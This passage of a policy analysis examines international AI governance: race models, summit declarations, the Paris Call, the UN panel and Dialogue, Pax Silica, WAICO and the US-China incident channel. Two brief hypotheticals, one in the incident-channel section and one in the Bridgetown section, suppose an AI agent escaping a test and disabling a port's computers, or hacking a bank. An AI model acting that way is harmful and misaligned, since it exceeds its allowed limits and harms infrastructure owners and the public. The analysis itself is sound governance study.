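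People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing an imaginary race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A government has more to lose than someone playing a game, but it may face the same pressure to catch up.

China is perhaps four to nine months behind, which is close enough to make it this kind of laggard. In this model, chip controls could make the race more dangerous if they kept China behind but still in contention. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that outsiders should widen or narrow the gap. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, and doing so never increases the risk in their model.

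The state that is behind can also be the one that refuses to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each either pause or race. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. They express the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

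Suppose that the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. With equally capable states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply the following:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

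Now suppose that one state would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused, and that C is 2. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. But the laggard races even if the leader pauses, since a joint pause would leave it with a one-in-ten chance of winning. A deal that shared the benefits would give the laggard more reason to pause.

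### A worked example

The following calculation is an original illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published model. Count a side's own victory as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Let v be the value to that side of a rival's victory, which is 1 − e in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues. Let q be the side's chance of winning a race, provided the race does not end in catastrophe, and r the chance that it does. A deal divides the benefits evenly, which is worth (1 + v)/2 to each side, but still carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A side prefers the deal when

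0.9(1 + v)/2 > (1 − r)(q + (1 − q)v)

The table gives the risk that a race must exceed before a side prefers the deal.

| Value of a rival's victory | Equal rivals (q = 0.5) | Slight leader (q = 0.6) | Strong leader (q = 0.8) | Slight laggard (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 10% | 25% | 44% | Accepts at any risk |
| v = 0.2 | 10% | 21% | 36% | Accepts at any risk |
| v = 0.6 | 10% | 14% | 22% | 5% |

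When rivals are equally matched, v does not affect whether they should prefer a deal to a race. A race gives each side an even chance of winning or losing, and the deal gives it half the value of each outcome, so the safer option is better for both. Even two governments that detest each other's values should therefore accept any deal that is less dangerous than the race.

A deal requires the leader to give up part of its advantage, and that advantage is worth more to a leader that fears the other side's victory more. When v falls from 0.6 to 0, the slight leader's threshold rises from 14% to 25%, and the strong leader's from 22% to 44%. The slight laggard, by contrast, would accept the deal at v = 0.2 even if the race were completely safe, because the deal gives it a larger share than it could expect to win by racing.

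Value differences therefore matter most when power is unequal, and mostly because they affect whether the leader will accept a deal. A laggard that wants a deal could make one more likely by persuading the leader that it would not abuse a victory. Evidence about risk also matters most when the leader believes it. If the leader with a slight advantage at v = 0.2 puts the risk of a race at 15% and the laggard puts it at 40%, there will be no deal, even if the laggard is right.

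### Testing the assumptions

The example treats the risk of a race as fixed, but hostile rivals probably take more risks. Hostility would then raise both the leader's threshold for a deal and the actual danger, and it is not obvious which would rise faster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two fully informed teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 face a 67% risk, so the team slightly ahead would want a deal. If µ is 4 instead, so capability counts for much more than cutting corners, the risk is 23%, just below the 25% at which that team would accept one.

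Risk can also grow as a race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can sustain a safe pace, and it is no longer stable for both to race forever. In between, either outcome is stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

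Counting a catastrophe as 0 makes it no worse than a hated rival's victory at v = 0, though most people would think extinction is worse. If a catastrophe counts as −1, the slight leader's threshold at v = 0.2 falls from 21% to 14%.

The even split matters even more, because every threshold would return to 10% if the deal gave each side a share equal to its chance of winning the race. Suppose v is 0.2, q is 0.6 for the leader, and a race carries a 15% risk. The leader would refuse an even split, but both sides would accept a deal that gave the leader a share between about 55% and 64%. A larger share might mean a higher limit on chips or more say over when to raise a compute ceiling.

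The two sides would still have to agree on a figure within that range. The political scientist James Fearon objected in 1998 that games like the prisoner's dilemma leave out this bargaining, according to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*. Fearon added that states expecting a long future together can enforce a deal more easily, but may also be tempted to hold out for better terms. Wagner had already argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict.

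However, a deal need not divide a single prize. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much like the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If cooperation gave each side 80% of what it wanted, the slight leader at v = 0.2 would accept the deal even if the race carried no risk. But if slower progress reduced the deal's value to each side by a tenth, equal rivals would accept it only if the race risk were above 19%, instead of 10%.

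The calculation also assumes that nobody cheats. Each side would value the deal less the more it suspected the other of racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

Finally, the example has only two players, each with a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party also competes with opponents at home, and may care more about the next election than about a risk decades away. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentives to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. A deal between two governments could end the contest between them, but it would give neither much reason to consider the harm to third countries. Unless each government could bind its own companies, American companies would also keep racing one another, as would Chinese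 companies.

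## What countries have signed since 2023

The texts that governments have signed are better evidence of what they will accept than models of when rivals should prefer a deal. Since November 2023, governments have issued declarations at four global summits, drafted a treaty on AI and human rights, founded an organisation in Shanghai, and created a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations. None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may become or lets one state inspect another's data centres.

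| Text | Date | Who accepted it | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and others | Signed only | No | Binds states that ratify it, once in force |
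| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | None |
| Pax Silica declaration | December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Yes | No | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 86 countries | Yes | Yes | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | July 2026 | 29 countries at first | No | Yes | Founds an organisation |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 18 national leaders by late November | No | No | None |

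The United States and China both accepted only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and neither declaration binds anyone.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, but not to test or stop anything. Afterwards, Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up the institutes that later tested Kimi K3. The declaration may be only partly responsible for this work, because Britain had formed the team that became its institute months before the summit.

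Governments were more specific in the Seoul ministerial statement, where they agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, for example if it could give real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. The signatories planned to bring proposals for these thresholds to the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none.

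Companies promised more than governments did. Sixteen of them, including one from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each said it would publish thresholds for unacceptable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. As written, this restricts what companies can build and release, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them, and nobody can penalise it for doing so.

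At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance warned against excessive regulation and wanted to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

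A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). The declaration encourages energy-efficient systems and retraining for workers, and it points to several voluntary initiatives. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. In Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought the most important thing was that countries had made any at all.

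The number of signers tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, partly because Britain invited far fewer countries than India did. Over the same period, the subject moved from catastrophic harm to shared benefits. Governments sacrificed little depth to gain more signers, since the Bletchley declaration had little to begin with. But they did lose a joint statement, signed by both the United States and China, of which dangers worried them most.

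### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025.

Parties to the convention must make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They have to assess risks, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and keep records that make a challenge possible. If a welfare office used AI to cut off someone's payments, for example, that person should be able to find out enough to contest the decision.

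The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence or most research and development, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each government must apply the treaty to its own public bodies, but can either apply the same obligations to private companies or deal with them in some other way. Since private companies build nearly all the most capable models, a party could comply fully without changing how anyone trains them.

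Enforcement consists mainly of reports to a conference of the parties, along with whatever national oversight each party sets up. Poirier and Hoffman's review of treaties gives little reason to expect much from reporting alone.

Signing the convention shows that a government intends to consider joining, but it becomes a party only when it ratifies. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it still lacked these at the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures. The American signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Biden administration signed and the Trump administration has since taken a very different view of international rules.

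China did not help draft the convention. Once it is in force, countries that did not help draft it can join only by invitation, with the consent of every existing party. The convention goes further than a summit declaration, partly because it keeps out governments that might have objected.

### The Paris Call

In the autumn of 2026, a group of mostly middle-sized powers tried to revive discussion of catastrophic risk. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". El Khyat (2026), in *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*, counted 20 countries and the European Union among its supporters. Le Monde Informatique noted France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France launched its own call, which Finland and Norway also signed.

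The list of signers of the Paris Call grew quickly. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. On 23 November President Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, although the American government did not. Neither published list includes Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

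The Paris Call is unusual because several of the leading developers made commitments in it directly, rather than through their government. Its most demanding promise comes from these developers, who undertake to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

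Many of the other promises leave room to do nothing new:

- Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that fits existing arrangements. A company that already chooses its own evaluators could carry on as before.
- Signers will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In a country without such standards, there is nothing to comply with.
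- Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, but on a new mechanism for doing so they promise only to explore whether one would help.
- Signers will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. This is easier to check than the rest, because outsiders can see whether the results appear.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits verification. The difference may be only an editing slip between drafts, and the rest of the text doesn't explain how verification would work. Still, the governments have not all published the same promise on verification, the point that would matter most for a treaty.

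According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks effective enforcement. At the end of November, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. Denying them access would be the kind of penalty that Poirier and Hoffman found in more successful treaties. France could not impose it alone, however, because the EU makes the rules for its single market.

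### The UN panel and dialogue

The Global Digital Compact of 2024 led to two new UN bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, in one resolution. That consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's forty members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour.

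All 193 member states had seats at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. António Guterres opened it by saying that the panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue had to "give the world direction", according to the United Nations. But the General Assembly did not give the Dialogue power to adopt rules. The programme printed with the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing session, describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice.

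Guterres said after the Dialogue that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before, allAfrica reported. Tanner and colleagues summarised a private meeting of experts, some of whom saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one more session scheduled, in New York in May 2027, so the panel could later be producing evidence for a forum that no longer meets.

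Governments are paying more attention to AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about it at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. In the same week, Guterres warned the Security Council against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). But speeches commit governments to little, and the experts in July had doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on some specific problem.

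### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety organisations, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese-language news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The summit's non-binding Call to Action is mainly a request for governments, businesses, lenders and foundations to invest more in the global South's capacity to build and manage AI.

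Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could have a basic amount of computing power. Governments had put this kind of capacity-building first in the UN's consultation, and small states asked for it again at this meeting, which was about safety.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that a country buying access to a foreign model should have a "kill switch" to shut the model off in an emergency, and that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Both ideas are more specific than anything in the New Delhi Declaration. A government could write them into a purchase contract without waiting for a treaty, but the seller might refuse such terms from a customer as small as Barbados.

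At the summit, Guterres asked for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot yet carry out these measures. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but the formal call asked them only to begin discussions.

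A year would be fast for the UN, which took nearly 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first meeting of a forum that cannot adopt rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the deadline. Any framework with independent oversight of advanced models would also depend on the United States, which has most of the leading developers and had already voted against a panel that only writes reports.

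### What the United States rejects

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi. His speech there, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), contains the bluntest statement of the American position: "We totally reject global governance of AI." His reasons combine all three kinds of disagreement.

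Some of the argument is about values. Kratsios said AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and he warned countries against joining efforts that sacrifice "national self-determination". Someone who believes this would object to a global regulator even if it worked well.

Other parts are factual claims, so evidence could in principle change minds about them. Kratsios called the risks speculative and argued that focusing on them protects established companies from competition, shuts developing countries out of the AI economy and makes governments more likely to use AI for tyrannical control. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance if people had feared it less. A serious accident would make the risks less speculative, and economists can study whether safety rules protect large companies.

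The United States also has a commercial interest, since international rules that slowed adoption would hurt sales of American AI abroad. Kratsios told the audience that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He then announced new financing programmes and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers to help foreign governments that want to buy American AI.

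At the end of the same summit, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration creates no authority and requires nothing, so endorsing it contradicted the speech less than it might seem. But the speech had also warned against "purely symbolic" efforts, and a declaration with no concrete commitments fits that description. The administration probably cared more about what the text promoted than about whether it was symbolic. The New Delhi Declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, while the Paris statement of 2025, which the administration refused to sign, gave more space to inclusion and sustainability.

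The United States rejected both the Paris statement and the UN panel, though they would have required almost nothing of it, so the burden of complying cannot explain these choices. The votes on autonomous weapons had left open whether the administration also rejects international arrangements that involve no sacrifice. These choices show that it does, at least when the arrangements give a UN body a role. It might sincerely object to such bodies on grounds of sovereignty, or it might fear that a harmless panel will later recommend burdensome rules. Either way, a weaker text might not win American support if the UN were still in charge of it.

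The speech leaves more room for agreements between governments. Kratsios hoped that AI would create opportunities for "bilateral diplomacy", and the administration has signed several international texts that it designed.

### Pax Silica and the organisation in Shanghai

The main American project is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at its second summit, in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting AI growth.

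The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, but the initiative, unlike most of the other texts, is connected to physical goods. The Netherlands joined in June and Taiwan endorsed the principles separately, so Pax Silica now has ties to all three places that dominate the design, manufacture and printing of advanced chips. The initiative also plans a system to record where chips and minerals come from and to speed trusted shipments through customs, starting with Panama's ports. If members eventually gave one another preference in buying chips, other countries would have a strong reason to join.

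That is still a long way off. The State Department expects to fund three projects of $1 million to $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. By comparison, Kratsios said the four largest American companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. Several experts at the July meeting questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. Many of its members also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, after the US government temporarily held back an Anthropic model.

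China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the members will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Guterres attended the ceremony.

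*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. No Western country signed. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a self-published newsletter, cites China's foreign ministry as saying that by November China had ratified the agreement and the number of founding members had reached 38.

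Some of the experts at the July meeting dismissed the launch as being for show, with few senior signatories and no clear commitments. Ten of the 29 members are African, though the experts thought there were few. Their point about commitments is stronger, because WAICO's stated work is cooperation and capacity-building, and none of its announced aims would require China or anyone else to slow down. One speaker observed that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than by signing agreements.

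The United States chooses partners for its project that are useful to its supply chains and willing to align with it, while China lets any state join its own. Older Western groups chose members that shared their values. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 by mostly rich countries, made human rights and democratic values part of its purpose. The G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 also brought democracies together around a code of conduct for AI developers, but the G7 leaders' texts of June 2026 did not mention it. Because the United States is uninterested in rules, a group of democracies now has less to agree on.

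### Scoring fifteen bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure these differences. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chose fifteen prominent AI agreements and institutions and read the public documents that state their purposes. For each one, they scored the emphasis on sovereignty, development, openness, rights and safety as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined the scores as:

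orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Bodies that emphasise sovereignty and development score high, and those that emphasise rights and safety score low. Openness to members has a separate score, from 0 for a closed body to 1 for one that any state may join. Each body also gets up to five points for its formal structure, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

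| Body or text | Orientation | Open to members | Machinery (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seoul Declaration | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley Declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
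| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Among the cases Guey and colleagues examined, only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative that preceded it were open to every state and leaned more towards sovereignty and development than the UN bodies do. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put inequality between rich and poor countries at the centre of its work. The researchers conclude that WAICO fills a real gap, and the requests for computing power at Bridgetown suggest they are right about the demand.

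However, the formula adds three terms and subtracts only two, so a document that gave full weight to all five subjects would score +1.0 instead of 0. UNESCO scored exactly +1.0, which may reflect an interest in all five subjects rather than a preference for sovereignty. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a body could get it by balancing the subjects or by ignoring them all.

The openness score measures who may join, not how many countries have joined. WAICO gets 1.00 because any country may join, but it began with 29 members, about as many as signed at Bletchley, which gets 0.60. The African Union's AI strategy covers 55 states but gets 0.33 because it is regional.

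Another problem is that the index measures vocabulary. Kratsios's speech in New Delhi praised sovereign AI, open systems and help for developing countries. If a coder gave it full marks for those three subjects and half marks for rights and safety, it would score +2.0, the same as WAICO, even though the American and Chinese governments are rivals. The study groups Western bodies around rights and safety, which describes the EU well but no longer the United States. Including Pax Silica, which the study left out, might have shown this.

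Guey and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores, and they chose the two axes in advance instead of finding them in the data. They scored fifteen of more than a hundred cases. They finished the draft in June 2026, a month before governments signed the WAICO agreement, so they had to score WAICO on its announced intentions but scored some neighbouring cases on their finished legal texts. The July agreement supplied a charter and a list of members, which would raise WAICO's machinery score.

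They said in advance that it would count against their argument if any of three predictions about WAICO failed. They expected its members to be mostly developing countries outside the Western groups, which looks right so far. They also expected its founding terms to contain no political condition. That looks right too, although the UN Charter that members promise to uphold includes respect for human rights among its purposes. Their third prediction, that its membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, is mostly right, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

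### Whether the two blocs will harden

A country can still belong to both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO in July. It presumably wants both American chips and Chinese cooperation, and neither side has yet made it choose. Similarly, the experts at the July meeting noted that several companies were mixing American and Chinese models according to price and availability.

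Pax Silica is about who supplies chips and minerals, while WAICO mainly aims to help countries that have little AI of their own. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to become a place where developing countries work out a common position before taking it to larger forums. In that role it could strengthen the UN, which Chinese statements still present as the main venue for global rules.

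In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China sponsored another on capacity-building. Each country co-sponsored the other's text, and both passed by consensus. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) surveys existing efforts, including the two resolutions, and proposes a system centred on the UN. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and their contributors came from Chinese companies and from universities in Britain, Germany and Russia. The report was published by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted body. It criticises export controls and uses some of the Chinese government's diplomatic phrases, so it is better evidence of agreement among experts than among governments.

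The resolutions also predate the change of administration in Washington. Since then the United States has voted against the panel, and China has founded an organisation instead of relying on the UN alone. The experts at the July meeting worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage everyone to see AI governance as a contest between two sides.

A split over technical standards would do the most lasting damage. Tanner and colleagues report a concern that the United States and China may adopt different standards for AI agents. Kratsios announced an American initiative on agent standards in New Delhi. In Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models, and the Paris Call proposes a shared public collection of evaluation tools. These projects could build on one another. But if each side built its own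 tests and its companies designed products to pass them, an American regulator could learn little from a Chinese result, and the two governments would have no common measure of danger to put in a treaty.

Competition between forums can have benefits. Some scholars of AI governance argue that separate bodies can experiment and adapt where one central body might stall, and the record partly supports them. WAICO's promises to poorer countries put pressure on the United States to make offers too, and many of the programmes that Kratsios announced in New Delhi were for developing countries. Governments in Africa or Central Asia may get more help if they have a choice of suppliers.

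The blocs will probably coexist as long as countries can join one without losing anything in the other. Countries would soon have to choose between them if the United States made chip supplies conditional on avoiding Chinese models, or if China offered its best models only to WAICO members. Even then, a limit on advanced AI might be possible, because it depends mostly on the United States and China, which can negotiate without joining each other's bloc.

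## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents discussed it at all three of their meetings in 2026. So far the two governments have agreed to talk regularly and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They have also endorsed human control over some military decisions, although how many is unclear. They have not announced a limit on AI development or a way for each to check what the other is doing.

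### The nuclear statement of 2024

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should be prudent in developing military AI. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later. The agreement was more notable because China had suspended nuclear arms-control talks four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

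Neither country gave up much by promising to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that promise in 2022, alongside Britain and France, and there was no sign that China wanted a machine to launch missiles by itself. The promise also covered only the final decision. Before a president decides, software might classify a radar blip as a missile or rank possible targets. A president with six minutes to choose might follow the software's output without breaking the promise.

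The agreement did not lead to wider rules. In 2025, under President Trump, the United States voted against the UN resolution that demanded human control of nuclear weapons.

### Beijing and Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's advances and weaknesses. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted calmer relations partly to avoid new tariffs and export controls.

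The two governments described the Beijing meeting differently. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the American fact sheet reported agreement on denuclearising North Korea and on denying Iran a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements affirmed neither. An agreement that only one side reports may be less firm than it sounds.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. At talks the weekend before, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In public, the two presidents seemed far apart. On 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) interpreted this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said AI should always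 develop under human control.

Late the next evening, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

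Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that outperform the best human experts. This broad usage is probably harmless as long as everyone remembers it. But a later American official could argue that an "SI incident" must involve an extraordinarily capable model, and China could then complain that the United States had failed to report a serious accident with an ordinary one.

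China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

The governments also disagreed about where the dialogue might lead. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but could not let it "drift toward global governance". In his speech in New Delhi, he likewise rejected global rules but welcomed bilateral diplomacy.

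### What the incident channel lacks

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison shows how much remains to be done. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they specified the teleprinters and the route of the cable. In 1971 they added a list of events that each had to report to the other, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

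Berkowitz found it unclear which AI incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Bessent, who negotiated much of the arrangement, later said that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. But two days before the presidents met again in November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

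If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and disabled a Chinese port's computers, a quick warning could stop Chinese officials from mistaking the accident for an attack. That would benefit both countries, whatever their values. But the warning would also reveal what the agent could do and that its maker had lost control of it, and the company might be slow to tell even its own government. A channel for such warnings would also be little help with deliberate attacks, because a government that had ordered one would have strong reason to stay silent or lie.

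A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had shared a hotline since 2008. A channel between technical staff might be easier to keep open during a political dispute than one between ministers.

### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent set out American hopes for the next meeting. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared testing methods would be more useful than another declaration, because the two governments still lack a common measure of danger.

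Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Chinese account does not mention an agreement on military AI or any exchange of testing methods.

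The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, and called it very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human.

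The first version would cover a drone that chooses to fire on a single truck, but the others might not. None of them defines what a human has to do to be "involved". It could mean approving every target, or only switching on a thousand drones and leaving them unsupervised.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue announced in September | On "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November | On AI, with the next exchange in November |
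| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, as described after Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | AI in general always under human control |
| Wider rules, as discussed in Shenzhen | Trump opposed global regulation | Xi asked for US-Chinese coordination on safety |

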